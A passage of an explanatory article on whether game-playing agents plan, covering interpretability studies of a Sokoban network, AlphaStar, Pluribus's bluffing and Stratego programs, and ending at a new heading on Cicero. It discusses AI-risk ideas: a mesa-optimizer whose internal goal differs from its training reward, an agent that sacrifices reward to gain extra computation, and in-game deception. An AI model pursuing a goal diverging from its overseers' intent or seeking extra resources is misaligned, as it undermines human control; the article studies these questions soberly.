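Guez and colleagues then held the agent still for up to ten moves at the start of a level while the network kept updating its memory. With this extra time, the agent solved about 5% more of the levels in a harder, "medium" set. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory isn't laid out like the board, did not improve.

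"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" deliberately judged planning by behaviour. By its criteria, a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time, and the network did all three. Later researchers looked for plans inside the network.

### Finding the plans and changing them

Bush and colleagues trained a copy of the network and tested each of their three conditions for planning: that the network forms plans, that it evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and that the plans influence its actions.

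The researchers first trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board: whether the agent will step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. The main probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer of memory holds for that square. Slightly larger probes, which also used the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares, scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for each direction of box push, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes of the same size that used the board itself scored only about 0.4, so the network had already computed most of the information that the larger probes found in its memory.

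The answers, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The plan is therefore a map of what will happen on each square. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores an ordered list of its next ten actions and found little evidence that it does.

To see how plans develop, the researchers held the agent still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do improved over these passes, on average across 1,000 levels. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent from reaching another. A few passes later, it had replaced this plan with a longer route. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. It also planned routes from boxes to targets on boards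 with no agent, although some of these plans later disappeared and nobody has explained why.

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A probe scores each possible answer by multiplying the network's 32 numbers for a square by that answer's 32 weights and summing the results. Adding the weights for "never" to the network's numbers therefore makes the network represent that square as one the agent will not use. The researchers did this along the short route and added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

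| Layer changed | Agent's path | Random control | Box's path | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls varied widely from one set of weights to the next, but the gap is large in every row except the first box row. The researchers made these simple levels by hand, 200 of each type. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar changes in difficult levels and redirected a box in a chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The failures were often pushes that would have left the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

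There is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans was weaker at this stage, because it came mostly from watching plans change in selected examples. The network's resistance to bad pushes also supports the idea that it evaluates plans, but doesn't show how.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. The circle leaves the puzzle unchanged and lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 per move, but each move gives the network three more passes.

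Several results suggest that most of this pacing gives the agent time to plan. It usually starts within the first five moves, when a mistake does the most harm. It tends to start when the plan is poor, and the plan then improves by 0.96 percentage points per move, compared with 0.60 at similar times without pacing. Six moves of forced thinking time at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The agent then replaced much of its pacing with standing still, while the combined number of moves spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

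Extra thinking time seems to help by preventing greedy moves. Without it, the network pushes the first box onto a target about four moves too early in levels that it solves only with thinking time. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that with thinking time, the first three boxes in these levels reach their targets later, but the fourth reaches its target sooner.

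### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning process from the network's weights. The network's three memory layers contain 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 as path channels, which store future moves. If a box is to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel has high values on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel has high values on the next two.

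Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the information moves to a short-term channel.

The network fills in these channels using kernels, small tables of weights that calculate a square's new number from the old numbers on that square and its neighbours. The process has four parts, which overlap in time:

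1. **Starting.** Some kernels respond to boxes and targets on the board, and mark the first squares of possible routes beside them.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these routes a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a route more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels that extend routes spread these numbers back along a route that has hit an obstacle, which erases its last few squares and lets an alternative grow.
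4. **Competing.** On any one square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so the strongest direction wins.

The researchers checked these parts by interfering with them. In one large level, a route growing backwards from a target runs into a wall, and the network erases it and finds another. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In another level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, with neither selected.

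Another experiment tested how much the agent depends on what the path channels remember. Erasing the channels' stored values, so that the network had to recalculate them from a single view of the board, reduced the share of medium levels it solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3%.

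Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. In the main network, the competition between directions had appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion moves in its training.

### How this differs from textbook search

The Sokoban network works on routes for several boxes at once on a single map, extending each route from both the box and the target. This suits Sokoban, where the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. Unlike a tree search, the network doesn't appear to build complete future positions.

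In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They could find no value attached to each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

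The later study found something closer to search, in which the network represents rival routes at the same time and selects one. But it doesn't necessarily select the route that would earn the most reward. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of its target. The network selected the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, it selected the shorter one. The network normally selects short routes only because they tend to connect first.

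Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. Writers on AI risk worry that such a goal could differ from the one rewarded in training. Here the difference is harmless. The training reward penalizes every extra move, but the strength of a route in the path channels doesn't reflect its length. The goal is also very narrow, since all the network's plans are for moving boxes to targets.

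Parts of the agent's planning process remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box, then another, then returns to the first, and nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, though they found preliminary signs of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in a simple version of Pac-Man. Sokoban is unusually favourable because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, which few real tasks allow, and because each push affects only nearby squares.

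### What "model-free" means

The Sokoban agent is model-free, but its kernels contain part of an environment model. They encode where a box will be after a push in each direction, and the negative numbers at walls stop the network from planning impossible moves. The network learned this because it helped the agent earn reward, even though nobody supplied the knowledge or trained the network to predict the next board.

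Investigators therefore can't rule out planning just because an agent is labeled "model-free" and its code contains no model or search program. An explicit model also doesn't guarantee that planning matters much to an agent's play, as MuZero's results without search showed.

By Carlsmith's standard, the agent should also behave as we would predict a planner to, and in levels of the usual size it mostly does. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed its plan in three of five examples.

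The predictions become less reliable in larger levels. The network can't solve a simple zigzag corridor on a 16 × 16 board, however much thinking time it gets, because the numbers that represent a route fade as the route gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, it solved zigzags on boards up to 25 × 25. The same planning process can evidently handle longer routes, but training made it strong enough only for small boards.

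### The Sokoban agent and the four questions

The Sokoban agent chooses many of its actions by predicting their consequences, sometimes dozens of moves ahead. It meets Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning, at least on boards similar in size to those it trained on.

The agent has a partial model of the world, which covers walls, boxes, targets and the effects of pushes. This model exists in the network's weights and memory rather than in a separate program.

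The model includes the agent as something that moves around the board and pushes boxes. It doesn't include the computer or the people who run it, and the agent's observations contain no information about them.

The agent's plans don't involve real-world power, but when it paces, it gives up reward to get more computation and solves more puzzles as a result. It need not understand what computing power is good for to do this. Training could have made pacing more likely simply because episodes in which the agent paced before a difficult push tended to end better. None of these studies shows that the network predicts the benefit of extra computation, or that it could seek more in any way other than delaying its next push.

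## AlphaStar: long strategies from a policy network

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, carries out strategies that take many minutes to produce results, without using a search program. In 2019 it beat all but the very best human players. AlphaStar provides weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban agent does, even though its games look much more like planning. Studies found plans in the Sokoban agent's network, but nobody appears to have published a similar study of AlphaStar's.

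### What StarCraft II demands

Two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, soldiers, buildings and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings.

Early decisions can matter long afterwards. A player who spends the first resources on extra workers can build a larger army later, but may lose to an attack in the meantime. Players see the opponent's units only when their own are nearby, so they have to send scouts to find out what is coming. DeepMind compares the game to rock-paper-scissors in *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of an early version of the agent, because no single strategy is best.

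The final version of AlphaStar appears in Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. AlphaStar's network has a memory that carries over between steps. Each time it acts, it chooses a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before it next observes the game. It has no environment model for tree search.

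### Imitation, then reinforcement

Vinyals and colleagues first trained the network to imitate people by predicting players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22%, and then in 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This training alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The reward arrives thousands of actions after the opening, so training needs some way to tell which actions deserve credit. One of AlphaStar's methods credits each action with this quantity:

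Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁)

Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the expected result from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected result after taking action a in s. Suppose AlphaStar plays soundly and builds a strong economy, then wastes its army and loses. If V was 0.4 just before the blunder, the rule credits the earlier actions with 0.4 instead of −1. In tests against fixed opponents, adding this rule raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%.

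The value function thus connects early actions to late results. It is the only component that AlphaStar's designers built to predict how the game will end, and AlphaStar needs it only in training.

### The league

Plain self-play can go round in circles, with an agent learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of agents, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days as the system saved frozen copies. It had three kinds of learner:

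- **Main agents**, one per race, train to beat everyone in the league, including themselves. They are the agents that later played against people.
- **Main exploiters** train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that the whole league fails to handle.

Main agents play half of their games against past players, chosen with probability proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the main agent's win rate against that player and p is a positive constant. If p = 1 and a main agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would play them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

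### Where the strategies came from

AlphaStar used human games during reinforcement learning as well as for its initial imitation training. The researchers summarized each recorded game in a statistic called z, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made and recorded what else appeared during the game. For much of its training, a main agent received one of these summaries and earned extra reward for following it. It was also penalized whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network.

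Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data contributed, in a simplified setting with one map, one race and shorter training:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the build-order summaries as well | 1,540 |

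The agent without human data was rated below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which has a rating of 418 on this scale. Longer training might have helped it, but DeepMind wrote in its October 2019 announcement of the final version that an agent without prior knowledge had "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

In its games against people, AlphaStar received no summary and chose its own openings, but from a repertoire that people had largely devised and that training had kept close to human play. An agent that follows a build order is following a plan in the everyday sense, like a cook following a recipe, without having to work out why the steps come in that order.

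The league produced some strategies of its own. In the early version's league, agents came to favour building more workers than a base normally needs. The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer described the final version's strategies and style as "entirely their own". The league finds new strategies through trial and error. An exploiter happens to find an attack that works, and training changes the main agent's weights until it can counter the attack. This is similar to amortized planning, except that the league plays the moves and countermoves in real games instead of predicting them. A new strategy is therefore evidence about the league, and it doesn't show that the network looks ahead when it plays.

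### Results under human limits

In December 2018, the early version won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It could observe every visible unit on the map without moving a camera, and a later prototype that had to use a camera lost to MaNa. Korzekwa (2019) reports in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that many observers complained the program had won through superhuman speed and accuracy, and considers the complaint mostly correct. If it is, the ten wins are weak evidence of strategic skill.

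The final version had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It also decided in advance when to observe next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it reacted late to surprises. Speed explains less of this version's strength. In the simplified setting, halving the action limit lowered its Elo only from 1,540 to 1,536, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with no limit put more effort into controlling units and less into learning varied strategies.

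AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's public server, 30 games with each race. It won 25 games as Protoss (rating 6,275), 18 as Terran (6,048) and 18 as Zerg (5,835). These ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents could not prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't measure how well it withstands repeated play. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players identified an earlier version after noticing that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then began switching accounts. At a later exhibition, a newer version won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, but lost seven of ten to another player.

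### The weaknesses people found

In a Cannon Rush, a Protoss player builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base in the first few minutes. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu et al., 2023) describes published games in which grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as this one, and attributes the losses to AlphaStar rarely scouting effectively. Agents in the early version's league favoured cannon rushes at first but later abandoned them, so the final agents may have had too little practice against the strategy.

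Vinyals and colleagues observed that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar and saw a similar decline, but concluded that the exploiters were losing their ability to find weaknesses. The grandmasters won by exploiting weaknesses that the league had left in place, which favours the second explanation. Self-play similarly left KataGo open to the cyclic attack.

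The LessWrong post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019) argues that AlphaStar never reasons about how its opponent could respond to its actions. The post's main evidence is where AlphaStar puts its buildings. In one game, the version from midway through training trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can lift off and move aside, but AlphaStar destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units could get out. An agent that predicted the result of rebuilding should have waited a few seconds.

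The post also argues that AlphaStar's Zerg agents relied on early attacks, so the other agents never practised against a Zerg player who builds for the late game and were weaker against human Zerg players. The published ratings hardly support the claim that they were weaker against Zerg. The Terran agent scored lowest against Zerg, but by only 20 points, and the Protoss agent scored higher against Zerg than against Protoss. Each rating is based on 15 games or fewer.

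### What AlphaStar represents about its opponent

During training, the value function receives both players' observations. If the opponent is building an air force that AlphaStar has not seen, the value estimate can still fall, which makes the evaluation of AlphaStar's own actions more accurate. In tests against fixed opponents, the average win rate was 82% when the value function received the opponent's observations and 22% when it did not.

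The policy never receives this information and must rely on the opposing units it can see and its memory of earlier observations. It could learn that certain early sightings usually come before an air attack, and build defences in response, whether or not it represents the hidden aircraft, and nobody has established whether it does.

A similar agent does adapt to its opponents. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a main agent, also trained in a league, that counters flying Mutalisks with many Hydralisks, which can shoot air units. Against Lurkers, which attack from underground, it makes more Overseers, which can detect them. A learned rule that links each threat to its counter would be enough to produce this behavior.

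Huang and colleagues gave their agent, ROA-Star, a component trained to predict the opponent's hidden units and technology, and rewarded the agent when its scouting improved those predictions. ROA-Star won 35 of 65 games against four professionals. It also trained against better exploiters, so the wins can't be credited to opponent prediction alone, but they suggest that AlphaStar's representation of its opponents was incomplete.

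### Planning or trained reaction

Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar is an agentic planner. Suppose it builds a Stargate, the Protoss building that produces aircraft. If AlphaStar is planning, its network represents the later air attack and how it is likely to go, and builds the Stargate because of that prediction. If it is reacting, it builds the Stargate because doing so tended to win in similar situations. A reacting network might also store in memory that it is following an air strategy, which would keep its actions consistent for minutes without any prediction of the outcome.

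AlphaStar's mistakes can't show whether it plans, because KataGo certainly plans and still loses to the cyclic attack. The training method can't show this either. The model-free Sokoban agent learned to plan, despite the LessWrong post's claim that known reinforcement-learning architectures could never produce genuine causal reasoning. But that agent had the advantage of a memory laid out like the board, whereas AlphaStar compresses what it observes into lists of numbers before storing it.

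The nearest thing to a study of AlphaStar's internals is a study of OpenAI Five, a team of five model-free networks that plays the team battle game Dota 2. A game lasts about 40 minutes. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders, small networks that work like probes, to predict future events from the agent's memory. In a match against the world champions, a decoder predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In another game, the decoder stopped predicting an attack when an opposing player arrived to defend. Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

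This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the decoders also learned to predict when the enemy would destroy the team's own buildings, which the team was presumably not planning. Any good summary of the current situation can help a decoder predict the future, and Raiman and colleagues did not test whether altering the memory changed the team's behaviour.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that access to an agent's internal activity moderately improved predictions of its actions, both for a Sokoban-type network and for IMPALA, which the study classes as a non-planning agent. The activity may contain plans, or it may simply be easier to learn from than the raw observations.

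A convincing test of AlphaStar would adapt the three conditions that Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban:

1. **Find the plan.** Train probes on AlphaStar's memory to predict what army it will have in five minutes and where it will attack. They should do better than probes that receive only the observations so far.
2. **Change the plan.** Edit the memory so that it represents a ground attack instead of an air attack. AlphaStar should start different buildings now and later carry out the ground attack.
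3. **Check that predicted consequences matter.** Put AlphaStar in a situation that the league never produced, where its usual attack would fail for a reason it can observe. The plan should change before the attack begins.

The third part is crucial, because a memory that only records the current build order could pass the other two. The summaries, z, already work somewhat like this, since AlphaStar builds different things when given a different z.

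Outside researchers would need AlphaStar's trained weights to run the test. Vinyals and colleagues list game recordings, pseudocode and a detailed description of the network among their released material, but not the weights. An open-source agent of the same kind might work as a substitute.

### AlphaStar and the four questions

It is unknown whether AlphaStar chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Its play could come from learned planning, or from a large set of trained reactions that a memory keeps consistent. 80,000 Hours goes beyond the evidence when it lists AlphaStar among systems that already make and carry out plans.

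AlphaStar's knowledge covers the units, buildings and maps of StarCraft II, and the strategies common in human games and in the league. It has no separate environment model, so any predictions it makes about hidden parts of the map have to come from its weights and memory.

AlphaStar's observations include its own units and whatever it can see of the opponent's, but nothing about DeepMind or the computer. The people it played were trying to work out which accounts belonged to it, and it had no information about that either. In live games its actions took effect about 110 milliseconds late, which affected its play. Training games had no such delay, so AlphaStar had no chance to learn what the delay meant.

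AlphaStar's pursuit of resources and armies resembles power-seeking more closely than anything in chess or Sokoban does. But AlphaStar pursues them only within the game, and nothing in its training would teach it what power is useful for in the real world.

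## Pluribus: bluffing in poker

Like AlphaStar, the poker program Pluribus has to deal with hidden information, but its designers specified exactly how it should do so. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe how they built Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, and how it beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Pluribus bluffs on the basis of calculations about odds, although bluffing looks like a skill that depends on understanding other people.

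Pluribus learns a strategy through self-play and then searches before it acts, much as AlphaZero does. It therefore belongs in this comparison, even though it has no neural network and so isn't a deep reinforcement learner. Carlsmith's standard for planning doesn't depend on the algorithm, and the source of a bluff is easier to trace when there is no network to interpret.

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase the bet). If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the best cards win. A bluff is a bet with poor cards, meant to make the others fold.

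### How often to bluff

Suppose two players remain in the last round and the pot is 100. The bettor has cards that are certain either to win or to lose, and bets 100. The other player, the caller, can't tell which. Calling risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a fraction q of the bettor's bets are bluffs, a call earns on average:

200q − 100(1 − q) = 300q − 100

This is zero when q = 1/3, so calling and folding are equally good when one bet in three is a bluff. If the bettor bluffs more often, the caller should always call, and if less often, the caller should always fold. In general, according to the poker magazine Card Player, the share of bluffs should equal the bet divided by the sum of the pot and twice the bet. For a bet of 50 into the same pot, that is one bluff in four bets.

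The caller can find a similar balance by calling half the time, because a bluff that risks 100 to win 100 then earns nothing on average. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* derives the bluffing and calling frequencies for any ratio of pot to bet.

Bluffing is useful because it helps a player earn more with strong cards. Suppose the bettor has winning cards half the time. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller folds to every bet, and the bettor earns an average of 50 per deal. If the bettor also bets with half of the losing cards, one bet in three is a bluff, and the average rises to 75 whatever the caller does. Against a caller who calls half the time, the bluffs earn nothing on average, but the winning cards earn an average of 150 because the caller sometimes pays to see them.

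The calculation uses only the pot size, the bet size and how often the bettor has winning cards. It assumes that the caller will exploit a bettor who bluffs too much or too little, but the bettor needs no belief about what the caller is thinking. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown says Pluribus is "focused on playing a strategy that's unpredictable".

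### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned its strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, through counterfactual regret minimization. It began by playing at random against copies of itself. In each round of training, the program simulates a deal and goes back over one player's decisions, working out what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it knows the strategy of every copy at the table. It then updates a running total, the regret, for each action:

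R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v

Here v(a) is what action a would have earned, and v is what the player's current strategy earns on average. In later rounds, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring actions whose total is negative. If the totals are −20 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, the player calls 75% of the time and raises 25%.

In the one-round example, this process produces bluffing without any instruction to deceive. Against a copy that never bluffs, the caller learns to fold. Every bluff would then win 100, so the bettor's regret for not bluffing grows. As bluffs become common, calling wins more money, and bluffing becomes less attractive again. The frequencies swing back and forth, but their averages approach one bluff in three bets and one call in two.

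These averages form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, provided the rules favour neither side. With six players, the training method no longer guarantees an equilibrium, and a player following one could still lose on average. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed instead to beat strong human players.

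The full game has far too many situations to list in a table, so Pluribus considers only one to 14 bet sizes at a time, and after the first betting round the blueprint sorts the possible card combinations into 200 groups per round. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Renting that computing time would have cost about $144.

### Searching with hidden cards

Pluribus usually plays the first betting round from the blueprint. In later rounds, it searches for a better strategy, but it can't search the way a chess program does. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every choice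 is worth zero on average. A program that looks one step ahead and assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed therefore has no reason to prefer one, and may play rock every time. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every game.

Pluribus avoids this by letting players change strategy at the point where its search stops. Each remaining player, including Pluribus, chooses among four ways to continue: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that multiply the probability of folding, calling or raising by five and then rescale the probabilities. A plan that works against only one of these continuations scores badly, because the search assumes opponents will pick another. When less of the game remains, Pluribus searches to the end.

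Pluribus also has to avoid revealing its cards through its bets. Before acting, it calculates what it would do with every pair of cards it could be holding, balances its bets across all of them, and then plays the action for the pair it has.

### The matches with professionals

Pluribus played in two formats: one copy against five professionals, and five copies against one professional. The first format lasted 12 days and drew on a pool of 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Brown and Sandholm measured results in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet of 100 chips) per hand and used a statistical method to remove much of the effect of luck. Facebook AI (2019) later added Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best in the world at this form of poker, as the third human opponent in the second format.

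| Match | Hands | Pluribus's average win | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Five copies against Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

Elias and Ferguson together lost 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. The five copies of Pluribus couldn't collude against them, because Pluribus doesn't know who its opponents are. Pluribus was very probably stronger than the professionals as a group, since both main results are about two standard errors above zero. The result against Loeliger could easily be a tie.

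The professionals had thousands of hands to look for weaknesses in Pluribus. One of them, Jason Les, told Popular Science that he had tried hard to find a way to exploit it and failed. Play against these professionals was a weaker test than KataGo faced, because the programs that beat KataGo were trained specifically against it.

### Three meanings of opponent modelling

People use "opponent modelling" for at least three abilities, and a program can have one without the others.

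Pluribus assumes throughout that its opponents are competent. To estimate which cards they hold, it works out what it would have done in their place with each possible pair, and assumes that they did the same. AlphaZero's search similarly assumes that its opponent evaluates positions as AlphaZero does.

Another approach is to adapt to a particular opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, an adaptive player would learn to always play paper. Pluribus instead uses a fixed strategy, so it would play the same way against a champion and a beginner who made the same bets. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for not adapting: a player who adapts can be exploited in turn if the opponent changes strategy, and existing methods needed too many games to learn an opponent's habits. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) addresses how to find counter-strategies to particular opponents in large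 games.

The most demanding ability is representing what another player believes, which Pluribus can do in a limited way. For every player, including itself, it keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. These are the probabilities an outside observer would assign after seeing only the bets and the shared cards. In the one-round example, this observer would initially give the bettor a 1/2 chance of having winning cards. After a bet, the chance would rise to 2/3, because the bettor always bets with winning cards but only half the time with losing ones.

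Pluribus therefore represents something about how its play looks to an ideal observer who knows Pluribus's strategy and reasons perfectly. If a real player at the table were convinced that Pluribus never bluffs, these probabilities wouldn't change. Pluribus doesn't represent what the other players actually believe, and those beliefs matter more in games where people negotiate in words.

### Bluffing in Stratego

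Pluribus's method becomes impractical in games with much more hidden information than poker. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. When two pieces meet, both are revealed, and the higher-ranking one usually captures the other.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind neural network that plays Stratego without search or an explicit model of its opponent. It learned through self-play, with rewards adjusted to discourage moves it plays more often than a reference policy does. This adjustment keeps the two sides from endlessly adapting to each other's latest strategy. Once play stabilizes, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

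DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which put it in third place. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8 with a hidden Scout, a weak piece, as if the Scout were the 10, the strongest piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that made it look weak, and the opponent lost an 8 attacking it. Perolat and colleagues note that words like "deception" reflect how a human observer might naturally interpret these moves. This caution is sensible because the moves, like AlphaStar's, could be trained reactions that don't depend on representing what the opponent will conclude.

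DeepNash was probably weaker than its Gravon ranking suggests. According to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and its opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

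Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, is clearly superhuman. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, although Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

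Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos uses search to choose its moves. One network, trained on games that Ataraxos played against itself, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from these predictions, simulates play after each candidate move using its own network for both sides, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. Search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but only to 2,148 when the predictions were suited to an opponent who moves at random.

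Search can also fail when it assumes that an opponent plays as the agent does. Ataraxos normally stays close to the moves its network would play. When Sokota and colleagues removed this restriction, its rating fell to 1,733, far below the network's rating without search, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

Top players observed that Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do, and uses others that people consider far too risky. Programs built with the same techniques also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints and share a score. These programs learn to mislead or to inform depending on which the game rewards.

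Agents can play hidden-information games at a superhuman level without a separate network for guessing what is hidden. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained a network only on wins and losses in a real-time strategy game, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Pluribus and the four questions

After the first betting round, Pluribus chooses most of its actions by searching through their consequences, so it meets Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning. In the first round it mostly relies on the blueprint, which is amortized planning stored in a table. Ataraxos also plans, but DeepNash's play, like AlphaStar's, doesn't settle whether it does.

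Pluribus's model covers the rules of poker, the cards and the bets, and groups many similar situations together. Its designers supplied the rules, and it learned the strategies through self-play.

The model includes Pluribus as a player whose bets reveal information about its cards, which is more than AlphaZero represents about itself. It represents opponents only by the cards they might hold and how they might play the rest of the hand. It doesn't include the computer Pluribus runs on or the people who run the program.

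Pluribus's planning treated chips only as a score. Every hand in its matches started with 10,000 chips per player, so it couldn't build up a stack from one hand to the next, and its plans never extended to anything that winnings could buy. But people play poker for money, which is a form of real-world power, and Brown and Sandholm kept the code private because they judged the risk of releasing it too great.

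## Cicero: negotiation with people

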